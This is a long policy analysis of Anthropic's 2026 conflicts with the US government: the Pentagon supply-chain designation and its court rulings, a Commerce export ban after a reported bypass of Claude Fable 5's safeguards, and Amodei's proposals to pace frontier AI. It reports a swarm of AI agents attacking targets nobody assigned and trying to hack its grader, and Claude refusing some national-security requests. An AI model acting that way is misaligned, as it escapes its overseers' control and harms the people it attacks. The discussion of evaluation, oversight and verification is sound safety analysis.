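Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. In a post reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Jacob_Peacock, 2026), he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and demanded access for "every LAWFUL purpose". President Trump said the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then ordered the products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

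Hegseth had implied that military contractors would have to stop all business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that he had no such power, and that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The distinction mattered to Anthropic because many large companies do at least some work for the Pentagon.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to sue. He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition, and wrote that the two sides had "much more in common" than differences. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* called this "corporate groveling". The tone was deferential, but Amodei kept both restrictions.

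The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
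| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic's open enforcement of its terms was not sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had violated the First Amendment. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'".

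The appeals court considered the broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as covering any control over how a product works, whatever the motive, so training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not to punish the company for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

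The majority's reading could affect AI safety well beyond this case. Under it, every major US developer manipulates its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon must still find a significant risk and conclude that no milder measure would be enough. But a developer whose safeguards against biological or cyber attacks interfered with lawful military work could face the same argument, and the safest choice for a company seeking Pentagon contracts would be to train fewer restrictions into its models.

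The Pentagon's practical case was stronger than Hegseth's language suggests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which is sympathetic to the department, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Anthropic had developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work. Commanders had some reason to fear that a model might refuse at a bad moment. But that is a reason to test the model or buy another one, which Amodei had said the department was free to do. It does not justify giving a company that states its limits in advance a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

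On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until the court acts.

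### Whether the dispute weakened the United States

Some former national security officials argue that the exclusion harms the American lead in AI. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's edge in AI.

The Pentagon found Claude useful. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other models. The military has therefore lost one of the best American systems, but it still has others, and the loss does not help Chinese developers build better models.

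The Pentagon may also face similar limits from OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the department on the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its defence contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The two companies' terms may differ in wording or enforcement, but if they are as similar as OpenAI's description suggests, the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's insistence on the limits than to the limits themselves.

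Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a broader reason in November, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic says it had dropped all restrictions but its two exceptions, and Amodei's February statement listed operational planning among Claude's military uses. Michael may have been referring to the earlier terms.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its Pentagon contract. No court has checked this figure. The company could evidently bear the loss, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's November share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market listing. Even so, Anthropic took a serious risk in February, when it could not know how far the government would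 go. Its conduct is good evidence that Amodei means what he wrote about democracies, at least on surveillance.

It is weaker evidence about caution in building AI. Anthropic could have kept both restrictions while training new models as fast as possible, and a government that wanted to slow AI down could still have demanded "any lawful use".

### What "Policy on the AI Exponential" asked of the government

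In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he now wanted outside tests of AI models and a government power to block them, both modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The tests would cover models above a compute threshold and look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could also reverse a release. Amodei wanted its power limited to these four dangers, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

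He also wanted to limit what the state could do with AI. He proposed that courts or a legal review panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, that the law should ban their use inside the United States, and that Congress should stop agencies from using purchases to get around privacy protections. He also proposed that people facing government action should have a right to AI advice as good as the government's. These ideas partly answer the objection that a private company should not restrict an elected government, since Congress would set the limits.

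The essay also returns to the coalition of democracies. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He would require coalition members to reject AI-powered repression and coordinate their safety rules. The only delay he proposes is for a model that fails its tests.

### The directive of 12 June

Days later the government blocked an Anthropic model, though not in the way Amodei had proposed. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected users because of its hacking ability. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

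Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials then spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. This makes it unlikely that Amazon was simply sabotaging a competitor.

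When Amodei would not withdraw the model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or give any foreign national access to them, without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models. He had some grounds for concern, since Anthropic had reported that Chinese state hackers used Claude Code in 2025. But those hackers had evaded Anthropic's controls, and a ban based on nationality mainly stops people who are honest about their identity.

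The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies, under a 2018 law, that the department had reportedly never used. Export control experts pointed out that customers normally use AI models remotely, and the regulations do not control remote use. Anthropic had complained about the same gap when it asked Congress to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips.

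### How serious the weakness was

The public evidence does not suggest an emergency. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way past the safeguards. A demonstration had turned up a few minor, known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. No tester had found a way to unlock Fable's hacking abilities broadly.

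Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, said such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check whether Amazon had found more than Anthropic described.

If weaker rival models can find the same flaws, the technique had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, which is a good reason to think the safeguards mostly worked. But Anthropic also wrote that its defences made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This judgment uses the models competitors have already released as the standard, which the first version of the RSP ruled out.

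The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's attitude. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in how it dealt with the vulnerabilities and said this had damaged the government's trust. The official was anonymous and worked for one party to the dispute. Anthropic's pre-release testing is evidence against the charge, but its refusal to withdraw the model gives the charge some support, since it could have taken Fable offline for a few days while the two sides examined the evidence.

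Such a pause would barely have reduced the American lead over China, because Anthropic would have kept the model and could have kept developing the next one. It would have cost money and annoyed customers. Anthropic replied that recalling a model over every narrow weakness would stop all new releases across the industry, since no developer can make safeguards perfect. This is a good argument against a general rule, but it is less persuasive against a single short, voluntary pause, which is the kind of delay the buffer reading expects a company to accept when its country is ahead.

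### How access returned

Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials almost daily. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to Anthropic, the technique had produced only routine defensive work, so the classifier probably deprives some defenders of a useful tool. The classifier also suggests that a partial restriction could have met the government's concern without a worldwide shutdown.

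The government gained lasting influence over Anthropic's releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to give federal agencies its frontier models for testing before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

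Officials test the models before release and Anthropic reports misuse, which resembles some of what Amodei had requested. But the arrangement depends on one company's promises and one department's discretion, with no published standard for what would lead to another ban. Anthropic also agreed to it while its best products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares, so its promises are hard to call voluntary.

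### Whether Anthropic brought the ban on itself

According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI*, critics said Anthropic was getting what it had asked for. They were partly right, because Amodei had just written that Mythos proved AI models were tools of "national strategic consequence". Officials who took such statements seriously would act quickly on a report that the safeguards had failed.

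But the immediate cause of the directive was Amazon's report, and Lutnick did not use the kind of power Amodei had wanted. Amodei asked for outside testing, limits on the government's discretion and protection against arbitrary decisions. The directive had no public assessment behind it and applied to users by nationality, even though a dangerous model is also dangerous in American hands. Anthropic's warnings made a ban easier to justify, but there is no good evidence that they caused it. The episode does show that a company cannot expect a government that adopts its warnings to adopt its procedural safeguards as well.

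Anthropic's sympathisers saw the controls on its models as retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. That suspicion is reasonable, because Judge Lin later found an unlawful motive behind the first Pentagon designation. But the Commerce Department lifted the controls once Anthropic had made changes. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. General alarm about hacking, made worse by poor relations with Anthropic, explains the events better than retaliation alone.

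Jacobin itself sees the company and the White House as less divided than they seem, because both treat AI as a tool of competition between great powers. This view fits the June dispute well, since Anthropic argued about the evidence and the procedure but never denied that the government should keep dangerous models from foreign adversaries. It fits the Pentagon dispute less well, because the two sides disagreed about what the American government itself may do.

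In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, describes a familiar problem in which controls that are too loose let adversaries obtain the technology, while controls that are too strict cost American companies revenue and push buyers towards foreign alternatives. His examples include chips and chipmaking equipment, so his argument also applies to the controls Anthropic supports.

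The danger of driving buyers away is probably greater for models than for chips. China cannot quickly replace the most advanced chipmaking tools, but a business that loses Claude can download a Chinese open-weight model the same day. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that the fear of another shutdown was "a big advantage to open models". The 18-day interruption alone probably did not lead many customers to switch, but repeated shutdowns by Washington could undo some of what chip controls are supposed to achieve.

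Reinsch concludes that the United States should rely more on "running faster" than on hindering its competitor. This is troubling for someone worried about safety, because it gives up on gaining time by slowing China.

Lutnick's directive also fit poorly with Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, because it treated British and Japanese users like Russian ones. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. Allied governments now know that Washington can cut off their access within hours, which gives them a reason to build or buy AI that Washington does not control.

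## The 2026 proposal to slow AI while keeping ahead of China

In January 2026 Amodei thought a substantial slowdown in AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue even if democracies slowed down, but by September he was asking for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and that the United States should keep its lead over China while they do. A second part followed on 30 November, with principles for legislation and the news that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Anthropic had mostly argued for caution and for competition with China in separate documents. These essays combine the two arguments in one plan with dates and figures, so readers can check whether its parts are consistent.

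### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic and thought every frontier developer should act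 as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when others first proposed one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show researchers what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies spend it on alignment.

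This fills a gap in his earlier writing about China. His essay on DeepSeek did not say what a US lead was for, and in his ChinaTalk interview he had mentioned six months of safety work only as a possibility. Both of his new reasons come from what American companies' own systems had done, not from anything about China. He also asked for more caution when the best Chinese models were still only about eight months behind, while someone who saw his position as mainly about winning a race would have expected the opposite. However, his words changed more than Anthropic's actions did. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, noted the reversal since January but called the measures Anthropic took on its own modest.

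### Three steps and four levels of agreement

Under the first step, each frontier company would admit a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, and give them much the same access as employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same.

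In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's permission. This step deals with competition among American companies, which chip controls do not reduce.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four possible levels of agreement with China, each more ambitious than the last. The table's last column is an inference about what each level would require and does not come from Amodei.

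| Level | Agreement | What each country would have to know about the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI assistance for biological weapons | Whether its models refuse such requests, including models it keeps secret |
| 2 | Test powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks | Whether developers ran the tests and acted on the results |
| 3 | Limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | How much AI contributes to building the next model |
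| 4 | Pause development | Whether anyone is still training more capable models |

Amodei would begin with the narrow agreements. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei warned against being naive about China. According to UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, he argued that if democracies heavily restricted their own AI on the understanding that China would do the same, China might break the agreement once AI was powerful enough to give it geopolitical dominance. He therefore repeated Anthropic's earlier calls to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, stop unauthorised distillation, and protect model weights from theft.

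The proposal introduced a rule for how cautious the United States could be. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because China would move ahead if they slowed by more.

By his own figures, this rule allows only a short slowdown. In the November essay, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports, he wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Using up the whole lead would therefore provide six months to a year, but he wants a year or two. Any time beyond that lead has to come from slowing China, through controls or by agreement.

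Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. This is possible only if China slows down even more. The plan therefore depends on how well the controls work, and available estimates do not yet show the gap growing.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. The Indian Express reports that Amodei thinks widening the US lead over the next three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits. But he expects a dangerous swarm of agents to become possible within a year. If both estimates are right, that danger will arrive well before the United States has the bargaining position he wants. A wider lead could also make a pause harder to negotiate, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a country far behind has less reason to join one.

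Amodei can answer that the steps need not come in order, as he says in the essay. Companies can host evaluators now, and an agreement on biological weapons doesn't need a five-year lead. That is fair, but it means the safety benefits of the next year or two would come almost entirely from what Americans do at home. Chip controls would mainly affect how long Americans could sustain those efforts.

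### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
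2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators, on a model similar to bank supervision.
4. A much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
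5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. An agency such as CAISI would set the levels.

In June, Amodei had asked for the government to be able to block or reverse releases. Extending that power to training and internal use matters because a company could follow every rule about releases while using an unreleased model to build a better one. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the regulations.

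The fifth principle could restrain companies the most, but it is also the vaguest. Amodei did not propose capability levels or a way to measure whether safety matched them, so nobody can yet say whether the principle would have held back any existing model.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi supports most of the outline but doubts that it could constrain an unwilling company. He could not see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for a company to game, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its RSP alongside it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worried instead about government officials. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei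 does propose a defined administrative process for blocking a model, which matters to Anthropic because the Commerce Department shut its customers out of Fable 5 with hours' notice. Such a process can prevent some arbitrary decisions, but it cannot ensure that the regulator understands the models.

Zvi identifies three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Within days, all three were moving toward inclusion in the annual defence bill, while Amodei's five principles were still what he called an early outline. Congress could easily extend the American lead over China without passing the rules that would make American companies use that lead carefully.

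### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. The comparison is apt because the wait has little effect when AI gives researchers modest help, and the effect becomes large as AI takes over most of their work.

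Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model with the help of its old one, and its newest model would double the speed of the research. If the company uses the newest model immediately, the next one takes three months. If it waits 90 days first, it works at the old speed for three months, gets halfway, and finishes in another six weeks, about 45 days later than it would have without the wait. Anthropic's own trial wait of 14 days would cause a delay of about seven days.

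If the newest model speeds research up tenfold, the next model takes 18 days without a wait, about a month with a 14-day wait, and 99 days with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait would therefore only lessen the runaway that Amodei fears, but a legally required wait of 90 days would prevent it, at least while older models cannot do the work quickly by themselves.

The same arithmetic shows why he eventually needs China to accept a similar limit. In the tenfold case, an American company loses 81 days with every new model. If a Chinese developer's AI could speed up its research as much, and the developer did not have to wait, it would make up a 12-month lead by the fifth model. A speed limit takes little from the leader's advantage only while the follower is too far behind to speed up its own research this way, or obeys the same limit.

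The rule would also be hard to write. It applies to a "much more capable" model, so a company might improve its models in small steps that each fall short of the definition. The exception for safety work is sensible, but somebody would have to decide which projects qualify, because research that makes a model easier to direct often makes it more useful too.

### What Anthropic did without waiting for a law

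Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November. Amodei announced that the company would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Except for safety work, it now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models.

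Diario TI adds that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move or add more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but this kind of work both protects the American lead and makes the models safer.

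Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he estimates over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Those rivals had not stopped, and Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

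Anthropic therefore made a real sacrifice by delaying, without waiting for China, Google or Congress to act. It had dropped the general pledge to pause from its RSP in February, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. On the buffer reading, a company should act this way when its country is far enough ahead to slow down.

The six-week delay is still weak evidence. Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time, and Amodei describes the company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have needed anyway. A second delay in January, while competitors were releasing better models, would be much stronger evidence because Anthropic would know what it was giving up.

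The hold on releases has no end date and may cost more. It should reduce distillation and misuse. But it doesn't stop Anthropic from using an unreleased model internally after the 14 days, so it delays revenue more than capabilities.

The embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic and could eventually check claims like these. But Zvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because both companies have intellectual property to protect. In The New Indian Express, Sinha objects to the comparison with banking because bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas these evaluators enter at the company's invitation, and the company keeps a "narrow" power to redact what they write. He also reports David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Under a legal requirement, as in the third principle,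 evaluators would not need an invitation, but the conflict of interest would remain unless someone other than the companies chose and paid them.

### Whether the United States could slow down alone

According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks US companies should not slow down unilaterally if Chinese developers are free to keep advancing. Some who want more caution think he worries too much about China. Zvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and particularly doubts that China would advance the frontier on its own if it caught up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also considers China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are now well ahead of everyone else.

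The difference is smaller than it seems. By Zvi's account, Amodei also says that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he acted on that view with the six-week delay. Nobody in this debate has shown that a delay of weeks would let China overtake the United States. CAISI estimates the US lead at about eight months, which would not cover a delay of a year or two unless Chinese progress depended so heavily on copying American models that it slowed down too.

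If Zvi is right that a Chinese developer would not push the frontier after catching up, the United States would lose less by being caught. But Amodei fears that a government might keep its best model secret and use it for military ends. A model that its opponents could not defend against would be enough for that, even if the government had not been the first to invent anything.

### What a lead consists of, and who controls the leader's AI

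Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing and the everyday use of AI. Amodei gives AI-driven drones as an example of military domination, but drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. Bauschard writes that a difference in capability matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing a cyberattack that the other can neither detect nor recover from.

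This criticism matters in practice because Amodei makes the permitted amount of slowing depend on the size of the lead. A regulator applying his rule would need to know which lead to measure, and the lead could differ by months from one skill to another, as Kimi K3's results in the simulated network attack suggested. Amodei's best defence is that powerful AI would eventually improve everything on Bauschard's list, including the design of factories and drones. That makes the general ability of models reasonable to watch, although turning that ability into weapons would still take time.

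Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. If humans lose control of AI, it matters little which country was ahead in developing it.

Amodei has partly anticipated this. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he argues that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". On this view, whoever is most careful should lead, since that lowers the chance of both losing control and tyranny. But the attack that changed Amodei's mind came from an American company's agents, and he says similar incidents have happened across the industry. American companies' published safety work suggests that they may be more careful than Chinese ones, but they had not prevented the problem. The strength of his argument for an American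 lead therefore depends on the rules and habits he was asking American companies to adopt.

### Negotiating with a country described as a grave danger

Bauschard also quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would put America and everyone else in "grave danger". Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such language. He was at least as concerned about its effect on Western countries. He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though he acknowledged that the study covered the public rather than leaders. Export controls might be sound, he wrote, but putting them first risked gaining material leverage while losing political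 room for manoeuvre. He suggested talking about what both sides stand to lose.

The Chinese response gave him some support. On 13 September the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of hidden clauses to contain China. According to UDN's summary, the commentary accepted that AI poses real dangers to everyone, including loss of control. But it said the essay's true aim was to preserve Washington's monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance, and that a slowdown without China would be pointless. Alberto attributes the "Cold War" phrase to Xi Jinping, but UDN traces it to the newspaper. The Foreign Ministry was milder. Asked about similar remarks by Elon Musk and others, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interests.

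Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, thought the essay reflected both a genuine rise in the risks and continuing hostility to China, according to World Journal's *美大佬喊「AI煞車」*. He thought people would inevitably also see a call to slow down as an attempt to hold back competitors, because Chinese models were cheap, widely used and catching up fast.

The Global Times was wrong to suggest that Amodei wanted to exclude China from governance, since an agreement with China is his third step. But it was right about the order of events, because he would have China accept limits after the United States had spent several years restricting its access to chips and widening its own lead. Readers in Washington can see the proposal as a plan for safe development, while readers in Beijing can see it as a demand to negotiate from weakness, and both readings are accurate.

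Hostile language does not rule out agreement, however. Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles they had aimed at each other. Each had strong reasons to fear the other and could see what it would gain from a limit. The important difference is that the two had roughly equal missile forces by then, whereas Amodei wants to negotiate with as large an advantage as possible.

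### The US–China dialogue of September 2026

A partial test came later in September, when the two governments agreed during Xi's visit to the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks about AI. Axios reported the American announcement of 25 September in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the next exchange due by November. China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, which The Express Tribune covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in names left room for disagreement about how seriously each side takes superintelligence.

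The agreement came less than two weeks after the Global Times attacked Amodei's essay, while Washington was restricting chips and accusing Chinese companies of distillation. So pressure does not rule out talks, or at least an agreement to hold them.

It is much harder to say that the pressure helped. The two governments announced the dialogue alongside an understanding on tariffs, so it may have been part of a larger bargain. An incident hotline also requires very little of either side. It would be useful if an escaped swarm of agents started attacking computers in both countries, but neither country has to slow its AI development to have one. A hotline comes before the first level on Amodei's scale.

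The United States also did not relax its controls in return. The next exchange was due by November. On the 19th of that month, a new US licensing rule took effect for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and Congress was preparing further restrictions. Amodei applauded the hotline in a footnote on 30 November but cited no results from it. Anthropic had argued in May that talks were most likely to succeed once America had defended its compute advantage. The September agreement shows that some talks can begin earlier. A deal on tests or biological weapons while the chip controls remained in force would be much better evidence for combining talks with controls.

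### Verifying a speed limit

SALT could work because missiles are large and satellites can count them. Sinha gives another Cold War example in The New Indian Express, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance.

Nobody can see the rate of self-improvement from outside. As Sinha puts it, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to get around limits on inputs such as computing power. For domestic law he prefers limits based on what models can do, which makes sense when evaluators can test the models inside a company. Checking such limits between rival states requires much more access than satellites provide.

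The evaluators from his first step might supply it. He calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and in principle China and the United States could each accept such inspectors. But if American companies hesitate to show everything to an American non-profit, a Chinese developer is unlikely to give foreigners access to its offices and computers. While checking that a developer was keeping its promise, inspectors would also learn the methods that make its models good. Each government would also suspect the other of running its real project somewhere else.

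A cruder agreement would be easier to check. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the US and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build, because self-improving AI will need enormous new capacity. Construction sites and power stations are visible, so checking compliance would be much closer to counting missiles.

Its weakness is that existing data centres would keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If half of the fourfold yearly fall in costs that Amodei estimated came from hardware that the agreement kept out, better methods alone would still double each year what a fixed stock of chips could do. The limit would slow progress without stopping it, as pacing is meant to. It would also freeze America's advantage in computing power, so China would probably demand a larger allowance. Amodei's plan to widen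 the advantage first would make this demand the hardest part of the negotiation.

The difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason to expect little from levels 3 and 4 for now, but it is a weaker objection to the lower levels. Many of China's best models have public weights, and CAISI already tests whether they help with biological weapons and hacking. An agreement on released models could start from tests that both sides can repeat.

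### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within two days, but President Trump did not. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. It also reports that he said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

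Amodei shares much of this view of what is at stake. Trump's conclusion follows if one also assumes that losing control of AI is not a serious possibility. Amodei's case for slowing down rests on that possibility, but a politician can accept his argument about China and ignore the rest. Critics of race rhetoric had warned about this, and in the month when Amodei most needed the government's help, the president was refusing it on the grounds that AI is a race.

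The refusal was only partial. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including Anthropic. Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement for the companies to "self-police". It has no legal force and does not set a pace for anyone. Apart from the dialogue with China, the administration had accepted the least demanding parts of pacing, while Congress moved ahead with the chip controls.

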